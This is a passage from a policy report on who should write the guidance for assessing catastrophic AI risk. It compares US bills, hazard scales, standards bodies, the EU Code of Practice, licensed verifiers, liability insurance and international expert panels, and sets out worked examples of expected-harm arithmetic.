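| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler (House) | NSA carries out reviews | NSA | Introduced 18 September |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (Senate) | NIST, with other agencies | Government, outside testers and auditors | Principles released 7 October, without bill text |
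| Safety and Security Framework | None named | NIST, Energy laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Outline from November, without bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (House) | Commerce Department | Federal evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Senate) | Commerce Department | Independent organisations | Introduced |
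| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (House) | No binding federal standards | Independent organisations | Revised bill |

The American AI Security Act, a bill sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory and extend it beyond hacking, but the NSA has much less expertise in biology than in computers.

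Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would rely on NIST for "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from test environments. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them.

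NIST would thus keep its technical role, but following its documents would become a condition for release. The "measurable" part of Cantwell's plan is hard to carry out, because nobody can yet measure the chance of most of these events. The framework gives NIST no deadline and leaves enforcement open. Cantwell's committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says AI has "no common measuring stick". It would give the agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level and a plan for implementing them. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would deal only with national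 security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

The plan assigns the scale to a long list of agencies but puts none in charge. If health officials thought a model belonged at level four and intelligence officials thought level three, someone would have to decide. Six months is also a short time for so many agencies to agree, even before they ask the public for comments.

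*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further proposals. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which avoids the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology feared. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would also let NIST's centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

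Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, the secretary could halt models without a settled method for choosing them. Voluntary guidance could supply a method sooner, because NIST can publish it without a new law.

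Senators have also discussed a less detailed approach. In September they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a "duty of care" would not require Congress to choose a method, but companies and courts would need some idea of what is reasonable. Official guidance on risk assessment would be an obvious place to look.

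None of these plans was close to becoming law in autumn 2026. In mid-September agreement was still "elusive" and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could make Cantwell chair of the Commerce Committee. The president could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In December, the three Commerce Department proposals had only one Republican sponsor between them, for the SAFE AI Act.

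### Does a hazard scale avoid estimating probabilities?

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not the harm is likely. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could reach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. The level a microbe requires depends on features such as how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Neither system requires an inspector to calculate the yearly chance of an accident before choosing a category.

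Guidance that lists tasks and the safeguards required for models that can do them is attractive for AI, where risk calculations are weakest. An examiner could check whether a model can do a listed task and then look up the required safeguards. Two companies with similar models would get the same requirements, which seldom happens when each writes its own framework.

The probabilities come back when someone decides which safeguards belong to which level. Suppose a level-three model could help someone kill 1,000 people and a level-four model could help someone kill a million. The rules require safeguards that let through one misuse attempt in 100 at level three and one in 1,000 at level four. If each model attracts ten serious attempts a year, and every attempt that gets through succeeds, the expected yearly deaths are

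level three: 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100

level four: 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The level-four safeguards are ten times better, but the remaining risk is 100 times higher. To reduce that risk to 100 deaths a year, the safeguards could let through only one attempt in 100,000. Without any improvement, they would be good enough if there were one serious attempt every ten years instead of ten every year. An agency that chose the original rules would have made a judgement about these numbers, even if it never wrote them down.

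Nuclear and biological categories contain hidden judgements of the same kind, but their authors had advantages that AI agencies lack. A facility with one gram of plutonium can't release a kilogram, so the amount on site limits the damage. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so if examiners rated models by the worst harm anyone could imagine, every capable model would end up on the top level. To avoid this, they would have to leave out outcomes they considered too unlikely, which requires judging probability. Laboratories also have decades of records of accidental infections, which can show when precautions are too weak. The November plan would test its levels against real incidents, but no AI incident has come close to the harm that the top level would describe.

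Placing a model on the scale can also require a probability. Suppose level two covers models that give beginners "substantial" help with making a virus. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI but could not rule out a large one, so one examiner could put the models it used on level one and another on level two. The names of the levels would not settle their disagreement about how much help is substantial and how sure an examiner must be.

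A hazard scale can still be a reasonable first version of guidance, since rough categories are quicker to write and easier to audit than full risk models. The agencies should publish the assumptions behind each level: how many serious attempts they expect, how often the safeguards may fail, and how much harm they will accept. If they can't defend a single figure, they can give a range or say that they chose the level by judgement. An outside expert who thought that a level-four model would attract 50 attempts a year instead of ten could then show that its safeguards needed to fail only a fifth as often.

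## Could standards committees, companies or an international panel write it instead?

A government can also rely on technical text that someone else writes. European law does this for lifts, toys and medical devices, whose makers can follow standards that private committees wrote. For catastrophic AI risk, the main alternatives to an agency are standards committees, independent experts like those who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, companies and their assessors, and international bodies.

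### Standards committees

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. After a project is proposed, a working group of experts from companies, universities and governments writes the text. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on a nearly final draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

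A standards committee typically takes about three years to produce a document. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between leading laboratories' model releases at about two months. At that pace, a laboratory could release 18 models while a committee worked on one document.

SC 42 has published standards on AI risk management, on impact assessments, and on the bodies that audit companies' AI management systems. These standards help a company organise its assessments, but not calculate the chance of an attack on the power grid. ISO documents also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm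 to people. A company using ISO 31000 could record a blackout mainly as a threat to its own reputation, while one using Guide 51 would have to consider the deaths it could cause. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also consist of national bodies, but larger countries' votes count for more. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment on each draft. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that another 17 organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, can comment but not vote. Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, limited resources and the difficulty of getting such a diverse group to agree.

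Work on the European standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, began in April 2024, according to Germany's standards body, DIN. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members in May 2026. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Germany's public comment period ended on 11 November, 31 months after the work began. The German edition of the draft cost at least €173.40, whereas NIST's drafts are free.

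The draft requires AI providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like the companies' own frameworks, doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission also asked for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not on systemic risks from frontier models, so finishing prEN 18228 wouldn't produce a harmonised standard that could replace the Code of Practice.

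To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a delayed AI standard if the first vote is positive. They will address comments from the first vote in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A smaller group will finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these steps could undermine consensus.

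CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is exceptional and temporary, and that all national members can still comment. That is less reassuring when the comments are about a method rather than wording. If a draft required assessors to multiply the probabilities of several attack steps as if they were independent, the first edition could still contain that mistake even after someone pointed it out. Companies that followed that edition might count as complying with the law until the next one, unless the Commission declined to recognise the standard.

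### NIST's zero drafts

To give standards committees a better start, NIST is testing "zero drafts", which it announced in March 2025. These are complete proposals for standards that NIST writes and then hands to a private standards body. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects public comments, and revises the text. People who would never join a standards committee can comment by email.

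Under NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, the draft would go to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed the project and SC 42 accepted it, the usual standards process would begin. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after that, and would have no more influence over it than an ordinary contributor. So even if a government agency wrote a careful section on catastrophic risk, the committee could weaken or remove it.

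NIST has so far avoided that problem by choosing less contentious material. It limits zero drafts to topics with "a science-backed body of work", and says AI testing is changing too fast for a standard to prescribe methods. The testing standard would instead define terms and help an organisation choose a suitable approach. Someone assessing the grid attack could use it to choose between an experiment, a red team and interviews for a given question, but not to turn the results into a probability.

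The outline also shows why a general standard may not be enough. NIST distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits a particular use. Validation requires the evaluator to know who will use the system and for what. A hospital buying diagnostic software can supply that information, but the developer of a frontier model can't predict all its users.

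Progress has been slow even before the formal process has begun. By 30 July 2026, 16 months after the announcement, NIST had released a public draft on AI documentation, but the testing standard was still an outline. If NIST submitted it in early 2027 and SC 42 took the usual three years, the standard would appear in 2030. The zero draft should shorten that, but nobody has shown by how much. Companies can use NIST's public text in the meantime, so it is worth writing even if the committee later changes it.

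### How independent experts drafted the EU Code

The Code of Practice took much less time than a typical standard. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, started the process on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups could comment. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote three drafts, in November, December and March. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline but less than ten months after the process began.

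The participants could comment on the text but had no vote on it, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs could therefore include subjects on which companies and campaigners disagreed, such as when a developer must let outsiders test a model. The AI Office organised the meetings, and the Commission and a board of member states' representatives then judged whether the Code was adequate.

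It also gave a few experts a lot of responsibility for technical choices, such as calling for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, later led the 2026 review of open problems in frontier AI risk management. That review found disagreement or missing methods at every stage of the process, so the drafters had no settled definition to copy into the Code.

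Ziosi and 16 others wrote a 2026 working paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on determining the state of the art in managing risks from general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues cite it when they say there is still no consensus. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions of the Code as standards develop.

The phrase can mean either the best current practice or the best available research. Companies' frameworks scored poorly on risk analysis in SaferAI's review, so a definition based on current practice would make a low standard official. A definition based on research might require something like SaferAI's six-step method, whose developers advise against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The AI Office could avoid both problems by listing the minimum contents of a risk model, such as its steps, ranges and sources, and updating the list every year.

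The most serious objection to this route is that companies choose whether to sign a code, so the people drafting it have a reason to weaken it until enough companies will sign. Campaign groups complained during the drafting that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The reply is that developers know most about their own systems, and that those who don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the chairs didn't give companies everything they wanted, but it doesn't show how much stricter the Code would have been without the companies' involvement.

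### Guidance from the companies themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as capability assessments, risk thresholds and safeguards. It needs the agreement of only a few companies, so it can finish a report in months. Ziosi and colleagues class its work as specific technical guidance that is easy to update.

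The companies' experience is useful because nobody else has run as many tests on frontier models. But any guidance they write would apply to them. If the Forum recommended a risk threshold that one member's next model would exceed, that member would have a strong reason to object, and no outsider would have a vote. An agency could use the Forum's reports as evidence of what is practical without treating them as a neutral account of what is safe.

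The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 also relies on the industry to supervise itself. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*) and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that its internal controls, outside audits and board reviews will later become law.

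### Licensed private verifiers

Several states want a more formal role for outsiders. In their plans, the government licenses "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI systems against stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills as of October 2026, including these:

| Law or bill | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Creates a state licence for verifiers, but doesn't require developers to use one |
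| Connecticut HB 5222 | Tests the idea with up to five verifiers, whose approval can help a company in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether verifiers would be useful |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Would require assessments by licensed verifiers every six months |

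A verifier still needs a method to apply. Under SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, California will convene working groups to help identify AI safety standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. These groups could write guidance themselves. Verifiers could also improve that guidance by reporting which methods failed, as long as they did not reveal which company they had assessed.

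Kalkar and colleagues want each verifier to write a plan before testing begins, naming the exact version of the system, the question to be answered, the methods and the evidence needed. If the company withheld some of that evidence, the verifier could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company might pass by withholding data that would have made it fail. Verifiers would also have to say when no reliable method exists, which could happen often for catastrophic risk.

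They also complain that current plans focus on frontier models and catastrophes and neglect the everyday harms of AI in workplaces and public services. That is a reason to give verifiers other work as well, but it doesn't make assessments of catastrophic risk less necessary.

The main objection to verifiers is that the companies they check would usually choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their investments. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. An AI developer could look for a lenient verifier in the same way. The pool of qualified people is also small, and many of them share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff.

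Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would assign a verifier to each assessment and pay it for completing agreed stages, regardless of its findings. The company could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a more lenient one. This would remove the verifier's most obvious incentive to be lenient. The scheme would also require a licensing body, a fund administrator and a system for certifying evaluators, most of which don't exist yet.

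### Insurers in place of auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that licensing can keep verifiers honest, because a government would need technical expertise to tell when a verifier was too lenient, and the reason for using verifiers was that governments lack that expertise. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underestimated the risk and lose customers if they overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without judging the safety of AI models itself.

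Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed to know which equipment was likely to start fires in the buildings they insured. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because people who buy a toaster don't want it to catch fire in their own kitchen. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so customers put less pressure on it to be careful.

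Insurers can also spread safety rules beyond their own customers. CSIS describes how insurers grade how rigorously communities enforce standards and set prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to adopt the standards insurers prefer. An insurer's conditions could become a form of guidance for AI in the same way. Regulators could make only limited use of these conditions if they stayed secret, so Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones.

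The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more money than it has. If an event has a yearly probability p and costs L, and the insurer can pay at most K, then

expected yearly cost to society = p × L

expected yearly cost to the insurer = p × (the smaller of L and K)

Suppose the insurer can pay up to $2 billion.

| | Serious incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
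| Damage | $500 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected yearly cost to society | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected yearly cost to the insurer | $10 million | $2 million |

The catastrophe is ten times worse for society on average, but the insurer has five times as much reason to study the smaller incident. Weil accepts this limit and says that insurance alone is not the answer to the most extreme risks. The essay suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and having the government cover part of the largest losses. Weil also argues that better security and containment would reduce both kinds of risk. That is probably true of cyberattacks, but an insurer might give little attention to a safeguard that worked only against an engineered pandemic.

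Pricing is another difficulty. According to an article published by LawAI, a research institute where Weil is a senior fellow, insurers probably won't have enough incidents to build statistical models of catastrophic AI risk. Insurers have struggled to reduce cyber risks for similar reasons. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They can charge more when they are unsure, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to assess. This shows that insurers can agree on a price, but not that they can estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

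Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. LawAI answers that insurers can still reduce harm where people would have too little reason to be careful even without insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. However, LawAI warns that if companies aren't legally liable for the harm they cause, insurance prices will no longer reflect the risk, even if a state makes the insurance compulsory.

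### International institutes and reports

Government AI institutes already work together across borders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed to refer to measurement, evaluation and science, first met in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The members agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many interested groups, repeated over time and reproducible. They have also run joint tests to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model.

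Two assessors could follow all six principles and still calculate the risk of a grid attack differently. But the joint tests address a problem that no single institute can solve. If a British team and a Japanese team get different scores because they phrase a question differently, written guidance can specify the phrasing. The network could extend this work from tests to risk models by giving each institute the same scenario and comparing the calculations. However, the network's decisions aren't binding, and a new government can change an institute's priorities, as happened in the United States in 2025.

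The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It doesn't recommend particular policies or provide a procedure for assessors. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also helped to draft the EU Code. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Countries nominate an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers decide on the content, so governments can't veto any of it.

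The United Nations created a separate scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025, which also summarises research without prescribing policy. People writing guidance could use reports like these to learn which methods have good evidence behind them, but they would still have to turn that evidence into instructions.

### A panel modelled on the IPCC

Participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling discussed a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Independent research groups build their own climate models, and the IPCC compares the results and explains where they agree. An AI panel could do the same with risk models from companies, universities and government institutes.

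Suppose three teams estimate the yearly damage from one kind of AI-assisted attack at $40 million, $150 million and $400 million. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, but all three teams find that protecting utilities' control networks would prevent more damage than filtering employees' email. The panel could recommend protecting the networks first while admitting that nobody knows the total. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one estimate.

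The strongest objection to an international panel is that governments could weaken its wording. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and any of them can hold up a sentence. Jackson and colleagues say that this need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI panel could face similar pressure from countries that want their own developers to succeed. In the example, governments would be most likely to approve the statement that damage will probably be "at least $40 million", because all three estimates support it. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would learn more from the three separate estimates, two of which exceed that limit.

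The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) shows how broad participation can lead to general statements. Its contributors include people from Chinese companies and universities, Western research groups and the United Nations. They call for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and open to review. But on catastrophic risks, the report says mainly that people don't understand the triggering conditions well enough and should assess them in advance. An assessor couldn't do much with that statement, although the subject is uncertain and the cautious wording isn't proof of political pressure.

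A panel can reduce the problem by publishing every team's estimate and assumptions, and asking governments to approve only the short summary. It could also let members publish dissenting views. These steps would help readers see when the agreed wording hides a serious disagreement, but the panel would still need access to companies' private data for outside teams to test the developers' assumptions.

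### Who builds, who checks and who decides

Each route has different weaknesses, so a government could divide the work. Some workshop participants thought that AI developers should build at least the first version of a risk model, because they have the test results and records of how people use their systems. Outside evaluators would then check it, challenge its assumptions and add their own information. For the grid attack, a developer might supply its AI model's success rate at finding software flaws, and an evaluator might replace the developer's guess about utilities' defences with data from the utilities.

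The workshop's clearest rule was that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it. Otherwise, an evaluator who had helped to choose a probability would have to criticise their own work to correct it. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI verifiers from selling advice on fixing the problems they find.

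Barring organisations from auditing developers they have advised could leave too few auditors while experts are scarce. If six organisations could assess biological risks and a developer had hired four of them as advisers, only two could audit it. Guidance could limit the ban to organisations that had worked for that developer in the past few years, and an administrator could assign the audit at random among the rest. Random assignment would make it harder for a developer to win over its auditor in advance.

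Neither the developer nor the evaluator should set the threshold. An evaluator can report a one-in-1,000 chance of mass deaths, but has no special authority to decide that the public should accept it. Kalkar and colleagues describe verifiers' findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. A legislature could set the general limit and a regulator could apply it to each system. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds set in advance to require simpler models that different teams can repeat, while researchers looking for new dangers can use more complicated ones.

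Kalkar and colleagues have a plan for who should see verifiers' reports, which is more detailed than the workshop's idea of tiered disclosure. Combining the two proposals would give something like this:

| Who | Job | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the first risk model | The full report on its own system |
| Outside evaluator | Checks and extends the risk model | All the evidence needed for the check, under confidentiality rules |
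| Licensing body | Approves evaluators and reviews their work | The full report |
| Regulator | Applies the threshold | The full report when it may need to act |
| Standards committee or expert panel | Improves the method | Anonymous results from many assessments |
| Companies that use the AI system | Protect their own operations | Findings that concern them |
| Public | Judges whether the system is working | The scope, result and limits of each assessment |

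Participants thought that the structure of a risk model might often be both safer to share and more useful than its exact numbers. For example, many people already know that an attacker must get from a utility's office network to its controls, but a figure showing that a certain AI model gets past one brand of equipment 80% of the time would be more useful to a criminal.

Keeping the numbers secret makes mistakes harder to find, so at least one independent team with permission to see them should repeat the calculation. A developer may also fear being sued if it shares a dangerous scenario before it has a safeguard. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such scenarios in good faith. Such a law would have to distinguish disclosure from negligence. Otherwise, a company could report a danger, do nothing about it and claim protection when someone was hurt.
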